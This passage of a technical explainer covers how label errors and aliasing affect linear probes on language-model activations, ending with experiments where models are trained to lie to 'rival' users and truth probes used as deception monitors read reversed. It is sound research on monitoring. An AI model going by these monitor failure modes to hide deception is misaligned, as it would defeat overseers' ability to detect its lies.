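Averaged over a dataset, this is the clean loss multiplied by one constant and increased by another, so the same weights minimise the noisy and clean losses. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the unhinged loss is the only convex loss, apart from rescaled and shifted versions of it, that ranks all classifiers in the same order with and without the noise. (A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum.) Because the unhinged loss has no lower limit, it needs a penalty on large weights. With the usual squared penalty and balanced classes, the best weights are proportional to the difference between the class means.

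With logistic regression, the sum of the losses under the correct and wrong labels rises from 1.4 at a score of 0 to 5.0 at a score of 5. Nearly all of the 5.0 comes from the wrong label, and the optimiser can sometimes reduce this loss by turning the weights away from the correct direction.

In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) constructed a dataset on which random label errors badly harm the trained classifier. The paper is about boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, but its argument also covers logistic regression on two features. The dataset has four examples, all positive, whose positions depend on a small number γ. With γ = 0.02, one example is at (1, 0), one is at (0.02, 0.10), and two are at (0.02, −0.02). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly.

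Suppose we train on many copies of these examples and flip 10% of the labels at random. Logistic regression without a constant term gives weights of about (2.5, 9.3). The example at (1, 0) scores 2.5 and the one at (0.02, 0.10) scores 0.98, but the other two score −0.14, so half of the examples are now on the wrong side.

The three examples near the origin need large weights to get confident scores. A large first weight would give them such scores, but it would greatly increase the loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0). A large second weight doesn't affect (1, 0). Each unit of it adds 0.10 to the score of one example and takes 0.02 from each of the other two, which lowers the total loss until those two are misclassified. Long and Servedio prove that such a dataset exists for every nonzero flip rate below one half and for a broad class of convex losses. Neither stopping training early nor limiting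 the sum of the weights' absolute values helps.

Training with the unhinged loss on the same data gives weights proportional to (0.265, 0.015) at any flip rate below one half, and these weights classify all four examples correctly. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested this with samples of 800 noisy examples from a version of the dataset with γ = ½. The hinge loss misclassified an average of 15% of test examples when 10% of labels were flipped, and 42% when 40% were flipped. The unhinged loss misclassified none in either case. A non-convex loss designed to resist noise also made no errors with up to 20% of labels flipped, but misclassified 22% of test examples with 30% flipped.

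### Does the counterexample apply to real probes?

The original example depends on leaving out the constant term. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a probe with a constant can solve it trivially by calling everything positive. Adding a negative example at −x for each positive example at x restores the problem, because the data are then symmetric, so the best constant is zero and the weights are the same as before.

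Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to the linear classifier rather than to the convex loss. This fits an earlier result by van Rooyen and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible classifier recovers the correct decisions under symmetric noise with any standard loss. Long and Servedio give a similar explanation themselves. A linear classifier has to choose between many errors with a small loss each and a few with a large loss, while a flexible one can give every example the same low confidence. But most probes are linear, so these results should do little to reassure a safety team.

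Logistic regression works well despite random label errors when the classes have a simple shape. In the example of the two round Gaussian clouds, each activation can be split into a part along the difference in means and a part at right angles to it. The second part has the same distribution in both classes, so it is unrelated to the label, whether or not the label has been flipped. Any weight on it only adds random variation to the score, which raises the average loss when the loss is convex. With unlimited data, logistic regression therefore puts no weight on that part and finds the same direction as it would from clean labels.

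In the counterexample, one example is 50 times as far from the correct boundary as the other three, which pull the weights in a direction that the distant example doesn't constrain. Activations with a few extreme outliers would resemble this data more than activations in two compact clouds would.

A strong penalty on the squared weights also protects logistic regression. It keeps the weights small, so all the scores stay near zero, where the loss is almost linear and therefore matches the unhinged loss up to scale. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as the penalty grows, the direction found by any smooth convex loss of this type approaches the unhinged solution. Least-squares regression resists random flips without a strong penalty. It multiplies the average of label times activation by a matrix computed from the activations alone, so symmetric flips only rescale the weights.

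A probe that resists noise can still be inaccurate. The unhinged loss guarantees only that the probe will be as good as it would have been with clean labels, and the difference in means may be a poor direction even then. On one of four standard datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues report, the hinge loss had an error rate of 5% with clean labels, 15% with 10% flips and 21% with 20% flips. The unhinged loss had an error rate of 19% in all three cases, so it did better only with 20% flips. On the iris dataset, both losses were perfect with clean labels, but with 40% flips the hinge loss had an error rate of 35%, compared with 13% for the unhinged loss.

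### When the probe can memorise its errors

A linear probe can also fit wrong labels perfectly when the activations have more dimensions than there are labels. With 3,584 dimensions and a constant term, a probe can fit any labelling of up to 3,585 examples, unless the examples line up in some special way. If the labels are coin flips, it can usually fit about twice that many.

A probe can fit individual mislabelled examples because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. Each example's activation therefore has a part that it shares with hardly any other example. By adding a little weight along that part, the optimiser can make one example's score match its wrong label while barely changing the other scores. On new inputs, these added weights act as random noise in the score.

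Logistic regression without a penalty keeps making such corrections until it has fitted every label, including the wrong ones. If about 20% of the labels are wrong but the probe classifies its training data perfectly, it has memorised the errors. The difference-in-means probe can't do this, because no single label has much influence on an average, but it still has the sampling error calculated above.

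Probe designs differ greatly in their capacity to memorise. For Qwen2.5-7B, Wu and Wei compare a probe that uses one layer at the last token, with 3,584 weights, and one that uses all 28 layers at every token, with 100,352. A dataset of 10,000 examples has more examples than the first probe has weights, but far fewer than the second has. Wu and Wei penalise large weights in both designs. For the single-layer probe, they tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.0001 to 1,000, and chose one for each training run.

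### A test on 113 datasets

If memorised errors are the problem, a probe with fewer, more meaningful inputs might do better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as mentions of living rooms.

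The team collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, it took activations from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using at most 1,024 training examples. It then flipped 0% to 50% of the training labels at random, in steps of five percentage points, and measured the probes' AUROC on a test set with no added flips.

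The experiment compared ordinary logistic regression on the activations with logistic regression on 128 of the about 16,000 features in a sparse autoencoder. The 128 chosen were those whose average activity differed most between the two labelled classes. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 numbers, so without a penalty the ordinary probe could have memorised every flipped label.

On average across the datasets, the features brought no meaningful improvement at any flip rate. The feature-based probe performed better on many individual combinations of dataset and flip rate, but it performed worse as the noise increased. Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B also showed no advantage under label noise.

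The way the team chose the features may explain part of this. Random flips shrink the difference between the classes by the same factor for every feature, so the relevant features should still rank highest, but the sampling error doesn't shrink. With 16,000 candidates and about a thousand labels, some irrelevant features will show a large difference by chance, and they displace relevant ones more easily as the true differences get smaller.

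#### Why noisy validation data can't pick the method

In their other experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose between methods. They trained all the candidates, kept the one with the highest validation AUROC, and checked whether adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the candidates improved the final test score. For label noise, they dropped this procedure because the flips had also corrupted the validation labels. They reasoned that someone with corrupted validation labels would do better to use whichever method had worked best elsewhere, so they compared one probe of each kind directly.

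Random flips in the validation set make it harder to tell which method is better, though they don't favour either one on average. With balanced classes and 40% flips, a true gap of 0.05 in AUROC shrinks to about 0.01. Holding out a fifth of 1,024 examples leaves about 200 for validation, and at that size an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. The two methods' scores tend to rise and fall together because they come from the same examples, which makes the gap somewhat easier to detect, but the choice between methods would still be close to random.

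The same problem affects the choice of penalty strength. The penalty stops logistic regression from memorising errors, so the right setting matters most when labels are noisy, which is also when the team has the least information about it. A small validation set with carefully checked labels would be more useful than a large noisy one.

#### The errors already in the data

The flips in this experiment added to any label errors already in the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues found signs of such errors in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was often active on sentences labelled grammatical. Many of these were ungrammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." They found similar cases with ordinary logistic regression.

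To estimate how common the errors were, the team asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. A similar check by CoLA's creators, using native English speakers, found 13% disagreement.

The vote can also be wrong. It rejected "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English. Linguists use sentences like this to study word order, and language models may mistake the rare construction for an error. The true error rate could therefore be well below 25%.

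Logistic regression and the feature-based probes all matched the vote about as often as CoLA's original labels did. If a random 25% of those labels were wrong, a probe trained on enough of them should have matched the vote more often than the labels did, because it would have learned the underlying rule and averaged out the mistakes. The lack of improvement could be sampling error, since there were so few training examples. But the probes may have learned some of the labellers' mistakes, which is possible only if those mistakes follow a pattern.

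On the sentences where the vote and the labels disagreed, the single-feature classifier matched the vote most often, followed by the probe with 128 features and then logistic regression. This may be because a classifier built on one feature has little capacity to learn a pattern of mistakes. But it may also have done well because it classified more sentences as ungrammatical.

### What the lost labels cost in practice

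Wu and Wei provide a way to estimate how much accuracy a probe loses when it is trained on fewer labels. They trained probes on 20 base models, using between 32 and one million labels, and looked for a formula that predicts the probe error (1 − AUROC). To get enough data, they built six datasets from minimal pairs. Each pair has a positive and a negative example that differ only in the words that determine the label.

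In all six tasks, the error starts near 0.5 and falls towards a floor as the number of labels grows. Larger models have a lower floor and approach it with fewer labels. For probes that judge whether a statement is true, using all layers of the Qwen2.5 models, the fitted law is

E = F + (0.5 − F) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where F = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

Here D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and F is the floor. Doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. The fraction is the share of the distance from guessing to the floor that remains. Across the 70 combinations of model size and label count used for the fit, the law's typical error is 0.03 and its largest is 0.115.

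We can illustrate the harm by combining this law with the multiplier for random flips, although the combination is untested. If a team has 10,000 labels for a 7B model and 20% are flipped, the labels are as useful as 3,600 clean ones, and the predicted probe error rises from about 0.14 to about 0.20. With 40% flipped, the predicted error is about 0.40, which is close to guessing. With 20% flipped, the team would need about 28,000 labels to get back to 0.14.

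These figures are probably too optimistic for this model. In Wu and Wei's measurements, the 7B probe needed about 6,200 labels to reach an error of 0.20 and 16,000 to reach 0.15, so its error with 10,000 labels is between 0.15 and 0.20. The multiplier comes from the difference-in-means probe, whereas a probe with 100,352 weights could memorise some of the flipped labels and be harmed more than the formula predicts.

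Random flips matter less for larger models and larger datasets. By the same calculation, flipping 20% of 10,000 labels raises the error of a 72B model's probe from about 0.08 to 0.10. With a million labels, flipping 20% raises the error of the 7B model's probe by only about 0.001, because the error is close to its floor with or without the flips.

Label noise can also change which probe is better. For Qwen2.5-32B, the small single-layer probe is more accurate when labels are scarce, and the all-layer probe overtakes it at about 9,100 labels. If 20% of the labels were flipped and both probes lost the same share of their effective data, the crossover would move to about 25,000 labels. With 15,000 labels, for example, the all-layer probe would be more accurate if the labels were clean but less accurate with this much noise. The crossover would be higher still if the all-layer probe also memorised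 more of the errors.

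## What changes when errors depend on the input?

Collecting more labels makes up for random errors, but not for errors that reverse the label on most examples of one kind. Suppose that 8% of a team's training data are harmful requests phrased as fiction, and that an LLM judge labels 70% of these benign. If the judge makes no other mistakes, only 5.6% of all labels are wrong. If the same number of errors were random, the relative signal strength would be 1 − 2 × 0.056 = 0.888, and the team would need about 27% more labels to train an equally good probe. But a probe that learns the judge's pattern of errors labels all the harmful fiction benign, so it is wrong on 8% of the data, compared with 5.6% for the judge.

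### Signal strength at a single point

Random flips weaken the labels equally everywhere. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that they therefore keep classifiers in the same order of expected error. When the flip rate varies, the signal has to be measured separately at each point. Zhu and colleagues do this in *Label Noise*, where the relative signal strength for two classes is

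M(x) = max( (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 )

As before, η is the chance that the clean label is positive and η̃ is the chance that the noisy label is positive. If the noisy and clean labels favour different classes, the ratio is negative and the formula sets it to zero.

If the harmful fiction is unmistakably harmful, η = 1 and η̃ = 0.3, so the ratio is −0.4 and M = 0. If the judge mislabelled only 40% of it, η̃ would be 0.6 and M would be 0.2. A sufficiently flexible probe would classify all of it correctly, given about 25 times as many examples of harmful fiction as it would need with clean labels. Raising the judge's error rate on this group from 40% to 60% increases the overall label error only from 3.2% to 4.8%, but increases the ideal probe's error from zero to 8%.

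The signal strength can also exceed 1. Suppose careful reviewers would call a borderline request harmful 55% of the time, while the judge always does. Then M = 0.5/0.05 = 10, because it takes far fewer of the judge's labels than the reviewers' to identify the more likely class.

Class-dependent noise can also reduce the signal to zero. When reviewers overlook 30% of deceptive answers, the noisy labels wrongly favour "honest" wherever η is between 0.5 and 0.71. *Label Noise* proves that, for two classes, the best decision is sure to stay the same whatever the true probabilities only if α(x) and β(x) are equal and below one half at every point. Their shared value may vary between points. If every example clearly belongs to one class, both rates only need to be below one half.

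### Why more labels don't remove the error

Zhu and colleagues prove two bounds on a classifier's excess error, which is its error rate on correctly labelled data minus the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve. The bounds use four quantities:

- κ is a signal strength above zero, chosen as a cut-off.
- ε is the largest share of examples whose signal strength may be at or below κ.
- n is the number of noisy labels.
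- V measures the flexibility of the set of classifiers under consideration. For two classes, it is the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way.

The upper bound applies to the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the noisy training labels. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its average excess error is at most

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n)

The lower bound applies to every learning method that uses only noisy labels. For any such method, there is a two-class problem with the given ε and κ on which the average excess error is at least about

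ε/2 + (1/κ)√(1/n)

The proof of the upper bound compares the true error rate with the error rate measured on noisy labels. Choosing the less likely class at a point x adds |2η − 1| to the first rate at that point and |2η̃ − 1| to the second. Where the signal strength exceeds κ, the second increase is more than κ times the first, so a classifier's gap from the optimum on clean labels is at most 1/κ times its gap on noisy labels. More labels shrink this part of the error. Where the signal is weaker, the bound counts every example as an error, which adds ε.

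The lower bound holds because more labels improve the estimate of η̃ but don't determine η. Suppose that 30% of the labels on some type of fiction are "harmful". It could be that all the requests are harmful and the judge misses 70% of them, or that all are harmless and the judge wrongly flags 30%. Both possibilities produce the same data, however much the team collects. A method that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so no method can guarantee better than random guessing, which gets half of these examples wrong.

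Outside knowledge can resolve this ambiguity. In the opening example, the judge never flags a harmless request, so an ideal probe would give harmful fiction a probability of 0.3 and harmless requests a probability of zero. A threshold of 0.2 would separate them perfectly, but the team couldn't know to use it from the noisy labels alone. No threshold would help if the judge labelled all harmful fiction benign, just as a type of attack is always labelled benign when it appears only in traffic used as negatives.

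Examples with a weak but positive signal are less of a problem, because the right class can be learned from enough labels. *Label Noise* also covers the case where the share of examples with a positive signal below κ shrinks at least in proportion to κ. The error then approaches a floor set only by the examples with no signal. The remaining excess falls with the fourth root of n instead of the square root, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many.

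Measuring the signal point by point gives a much tighter bound than using the worst flip rate. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, had already proved an upper bound with a floor of 3ρ, where ρ is a limit on α(x) + β(x) that holds at every point. In the fiction example, ρ is at least 0.7, so the floor is at least 2.1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The newer bound gives 0.08. Im and Grigas also proved that, in the worst case, no method can avoid a floor proportional to the average noise rate, and they concluded that learning from noisy labels requires either some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

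### The case for ignoring the noise

The method that achieves the upper bound does not estimate the noise, correct the labels or remove suspicious examples, yet no other method can have a much better worst-case guarantee without more information.

This doesn't justify training a whole neural network on noisy labels, since a large network can memorise the errors. Zhu and colleagues recommend taking features from a network that wasn't trained on the noisy labels and fitting a simple classifier to those features. Probes on a language model's activations are trained in the same way.

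They tested it on CIFAR-N, two standard collections of small images, one with 10 classes and one with 100, labeled by human annotators. The classifier was ordinary logistic regression, with settings chosen by cross-validation on the noisy labels. The table shows its test accuracy on the 10-class images after training on clean labels and on the noisiest human labels, 40% of which were wrong.

| Features | Clean labels | 40% wrong |
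|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.4% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled ImageNet photos | 90.2% | 85.3% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the CIFAR images without labels | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels | 99.3% | 95.7% |

With DINOv2 features, the method beat the leading specialised methods on five of the six sets of noisy labels. On the 100-class images it reached 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best rival. The exception was the noisiest 10-class set, where a rival reached 96.3%. Much of the lead probably comes from DINOv2's features rather than ignoring the noise.

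Keeping the features frozen limited the damage from noisy labels. With a smaller version of DINOv2, continuing to train the whole network raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% when the labels were clean, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the noisiest human labels.

The best classifier lost less than four percentage points of accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimated the signal strength by fitting one linear classifier to the clean labels and another to the noisy ones, then comparing their predicted probabilities. The comparison suggests that the signal was zero on at most 4% of the images, which fits the small drop in accuracy. However, the estimate requires clean labels and depends on how good the two classifiers' probabilities are.

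A two-class probe is more vulnerable to label errors than a probe with more classes. With ten classes, the wrong labels for an image can be split among nine alternatives, so the right class can be the most common label even when most labels are wrong. A yes-or-no label has only one wrong value, so if the judge mislabels more than half of a group of clear-cut examples, the majority label is wrong.

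Even with ten classes, the pattern of errors made a large difference. With random errors in half the labels, the classifier on DINOv2 features was still 99.1% accurate. With synthetic errors that depended on the image, the paper's method was 98.2% accurate when 30% of the labels were wrong, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%.

### Gaps between the theorem and real probes

The upper bound assumes that the set of classifiers being searched includes the best one for the noisy labels. The set of linear probes may not. Suppose that harmfulness and fiction each lie along one direction in the activations. If the judge's only mistake is to call harmful fiction benign, the best rule for the noisy labels is "harmful and not fiction", which a linear probe can represent by subtracting the fiction feature from the harmfulness feature. But if the judge also flags 70% of harmless fiction, which makes up another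 8% of the data, the best rule becomes "harmful or fiction, but not both", which no linear probe can represent.

The limitation helps in this case, because a flexible classifier would learn both mistakes and be wrong on 16% of the data. If the other requests are evenly split between harmful and harmless, the linear probe that best fits the noisy labels learns only one mistake and is wrong on 8%. But a probe that is too simple can also fail where the signal is good. If the best linear probe's error rate on the noisy labels is δ higher than that of the best possible classifier, the bound grows by δ/κ. With δ = 0.02 and κ = 0.2, this adds ten percentage points to the bound.

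The theorem also concerns the classifier that makes the fewest errors, but logistic regression minimises a different loss. On Long and Servedio's four-example dataset with random flips, ε is zero and the best classifier is linear, yet logistic regression fails to find it.

The bound is also too loose to predict a probe's error on an ordinary-sized dataset. For a linear probe on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, V is 3,585. With 10,000 labels, √(V/n) is about 0.6, which is worse than guessing. It falls to 0.06 with a million labels, before including constants or dividing by κ. The theorem is more useful for identifying which errors extra labels can fix than for estimating how many labels a team needs.

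### Same error rate, different mistakes

In an early experiment from 2023, researchers tested how the pattern of label errors affects language models trained on those labels. They started with correct labels for several datasets and flipped enough of them to match a weaker model's error rate. Each version flipped a different set of examples: random ones, those with the longest prompts, those with the shortest prompts, those on which a well-trained strong model was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. They then trained a strong model on each version and on the labels the weaker model had actually produced.

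Although the error rates were equal, the strong model's accuracy varied widely. It often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when they were the weaker model's real mistakes, the strong model often improved at first and then began to copy them. It copied the errors on the longest prompts much sooner, since length is an easy pattern to learn.

The same researchers ran a version of the experiment with linear classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's activations, which is very close to training a probe. The teacher used only some of the numbers in each activation vector, while the student used all of them and so could imitate the teacher exactly. After training on 13,000 of the teacher's labels, the student was not much more accurate than the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of randomly flipped labels, the student became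 much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a teacher that used 300 numbers. The student ended up about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

In the most extreme test, the researchers put the weaker model's label in every prompt, so a student trained on those labels could simply copy them. The student closed about 0.2% of the accuracy gap between the weaker model and a student trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% when the prompts didn't include the label.

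### When can a probe avoid its labeller's mistakes?

Whether an error is systematic for a probe depends on the activations the probe takes as input. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that when one model labels data for another, there may be no random process. A judge model that always gives the same text the same label is either right or wrong about that text. But the probe's input is activations, not the cues that determine the judge's labels. If texts that the judge labels differently have similar activations, their labels partly average out, and the judge's systematic error affects the probe much as random noise would.

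Lang and colleagues express this in terms of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student can correct its teacher's mistakes if mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student usually classifies neighbours alike. To copy a mistake, such a student would also have to misclassify many correctly labelled neighbours, which would increase its training error.

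One test of the idea used film reviews and a very crude teacher. The teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. The student in this test was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text, and it corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. On negative reviews, the teacher's error rate was 11% and the student's was 4%. On positive reviews, the teacher's was 33% and the student's was 35%. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

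The theory predicted this difference. Mislabelled negative reviews were better connected to correctly labelled ones than mislabelled positive reviews were, so the upper bound on the student's error was 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive reviews. An average over both classes would have hidden that the student corrected only one kind of mistake.

#### How much of the error the features can express

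A student model may correct its teacher's errors even if it fits every wrong label in its training data. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) study a linear student trained on a teacher's labels that are barely better than guesses. The student has enough features to reproduce the teacher exactly, but the true direction is stronger in the student's features than in the teacher's. The student's accuracy approaches 100% with enough of these labels but stays near 50% with too few.

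Its accuracy depends on λ, the ratio between the true signal that survives in the student's score and the unrelated variation:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan(λ)

A ratio of 1 gives 75% accuracy and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. Wu and Sahai say their results also apply to probes on activations if the features sufficiently outnumber the labels. They expect, but don't prove, that a student trained by gradient descent will imitate its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features. A probe with 3,584 weights and 100,000 labels from one judge would be in that situation. More labels would help it average out random errors but might also teach it the judge's systematic errors more precisely.

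In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) identify which mistakes a student model copies from its teacher. They separate a model's main features, which reflect stable patterns in the data, from the rest. A mistake carries over to new examples when the teacher can't avoid it using its own main features and the student can express it using its main features.

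In their simplest example, the target is a number with variance 1. The teacher sees a signal in which 60% of the variance comes from the target and 40% from unrelated noise, so its mean squared error is 0.40. The student has a feature equal to the target and none that tracks the teacher's noise. The noise causes 0.24 of the teacher's error, which the student avoids. The student copies the other 0.16, which arises because the teacher's predictions are too close to zero. This remaining error would not affect a yes-or-no decision with its threshold at zero, because it changes the size of the prediction but not its sign.

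The theory also provides a way to measure, without task labels, the overlap between what the teacher misses and what the student can learn. Xue and colleagues found that this measure correlated strongly with the student's error in experiments on 52 language models. Computing it requires access to the teacher's internal representations, which a team doesn't have when the teacher is a human annotator or a judge available only through an API.

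#### Choosing between judges

A more accurate judge isn't always a better teacher. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive an exact formula for students that make a least-squares fit to fixed features. They divide the teacher's mean squared error into a part I that the student's features can express and a part O that they can't. If A is the error the student would have with perfect labels, then

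teacher's error = I + O
student's error = I + A

The student therefore beats its teacher only if O is greater than A. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A team can't tell from unlabelled data alone whether training a student will reduce or increase the error. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs and teacher outputs but different unknown targets. Training a student reduces the squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in the first case and increases it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the second. A team can distinguish the cases with clean labels, and the number of labels needed to choose among several teachers depends on the number of teachers rather than the size of the student's activations. Li and Cai's formula covers least-squares probes, but not logistic regression or settings that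 the team adjusts for each set of labels.

Other work from 2026 supports the same account in simplified models. For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that the student inherits the teacher's error in full in the directions it learns and suppresses it elsewhere. Anything the teacher can't represent limits the student's performance. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's. This requires a particular kind of target and the right stopping time; otherwise, the student may not improve at all.

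*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, different regularisation and early stopping as the usual explanations for a student outperforming its teacher. A team training probes can control some of these factors. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels.

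These results are only partly reassuring about LLM judges. A language model's activations probably represent many of the cues that mislead a judge, such as fiction, tone and length, so a probe trained on the judge's labels can learn to repeat the mistakes those cues cause. The grammar probes described earlier agreed with a panel of language models no more often than their training labels did, which is consistent with the probes copying label errors.

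Some patterned errors have little effect on a probe. When Subhnil and colleagues corrected their answer checker's format errors, the largest change in their reported results was a fall in one miss rate from 79.7% to 77.9%. This may be because the format of a final answer is hard to predict from the activations during earlier reasoning, which would make the checker's mistakes hard for the probe to learn. Even entirely correct labels can leave it unclear which property a probe has learned, if they fit two properties equally well. Jayabahu (2026) studies such probes in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

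## What does a probe measure when two properties fit the same labels?

When two properties have identical labels on every training example, which is called aliasing, correcting the labels doesn't help because none of them is wrong. A probe trained on these labels can score perfectly on validation data that resembles the training data and still fail on examples where the two properties differ.

For example, teams often train truth probes on situations in which the model is supposed to be honest, so the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. The two differ only when the model has a reason to lie, which is when a deception monitor matters.

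### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu isolates the problem in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as whether an access flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and every trial uses a new code for which letter means 0 and which means 1, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

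| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the two columns are the same. If one team trains a "truth probe" on these trials and another trains a "prescribed-answer probe", both give the optimiser the same data and get the same weights, so the labels can't show which name is right.

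On rival trials, the columns are opposites. Whenever the probe ranks two rival trials with different bits correctly for truth, it ranks them wrongly for the prescribed answer. With ties counted as half, this gives

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

A truth probe that scores near zero on rival trials is therefore also a nearly perfect detector of the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, until it lied to rivals on every trial. He then fitted logistic regression probes to the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. A final-layer probe fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, across three training runs of the model. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs.

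The 1.000 shows that Gemma's activations still contained the bit in a form that a linear probe can read. Without that result, the 0.006 might have suggested that training had taught Gemma to hide or erase the truth. Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would also have ranked the rival trials correctly, but the probe fitted on both kinds of trial learned a different direction. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.53 to 0.59.

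Aliasing doesn't always produce a reversed score, as these final-layer results show:

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | AUROC for truth, fitted on ally trials | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
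| Gemma-2-9B, told to lie to rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

The two versions of Llama differ only in the step size and batch size used in training. The model in the third row, like Mistral, learned to give every rival the same answer, which is false about half the time. The labels were aliased in all five cases, but the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials by truth in two and in reverse in three. In the reversed cases shown here, the probe still ranked the trials correctly at some earlier layers. A team with only honest examples would have no labels for finding where the ranking reverses.

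#### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often fit a new probe for each prompt or model version they compare, and interpret differences in the scores as changes in the model. Jayabahu tested this practice by giving Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights unchanged, 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. When each version had its own probe, fitted on its ally trials, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted under one reference instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

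For one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same activations. Both probes had classified every ally trial in the validation data correctly. With only about 350 ally trials for fitting and 4,096 numbers in each activation, many different directions can separate the trials perfectly. The model's behaviour doesn't explain the refitted scores either. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

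Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu fitted probes on prompts that stated the bit and applied them to prompts where Gemma had to infer it, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on the new prompts reached 1.000 in the later layers.

#### How far the result extends

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, twice as many as the ally-fitted one, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. Separating the labels therefore may not explain the whole gap between 0.006 and 1.000. However, a shortage of examples would normally move a score towards 0.5, not towards zero.

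Jayabahu thinks a more important limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. In another version, the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But three attempts to train a model to lie only to rivals about an inferred bit failed, so the near-zero result has been shown only for stated bits.

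A probe's ability to read the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it. Adding the direction learned from both kinds of trial to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains other probes' failures, such as the score of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues measured on part of MASK.

Aliasing can also be partial. If the labels record whether the instruction called for honesty or deception, they may differ from labels that record whether the model lied. Suppose each trial appears once under each instruction, and the deceptive instruction asks for a lie. The two sets of labels then agree at a rate of

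γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

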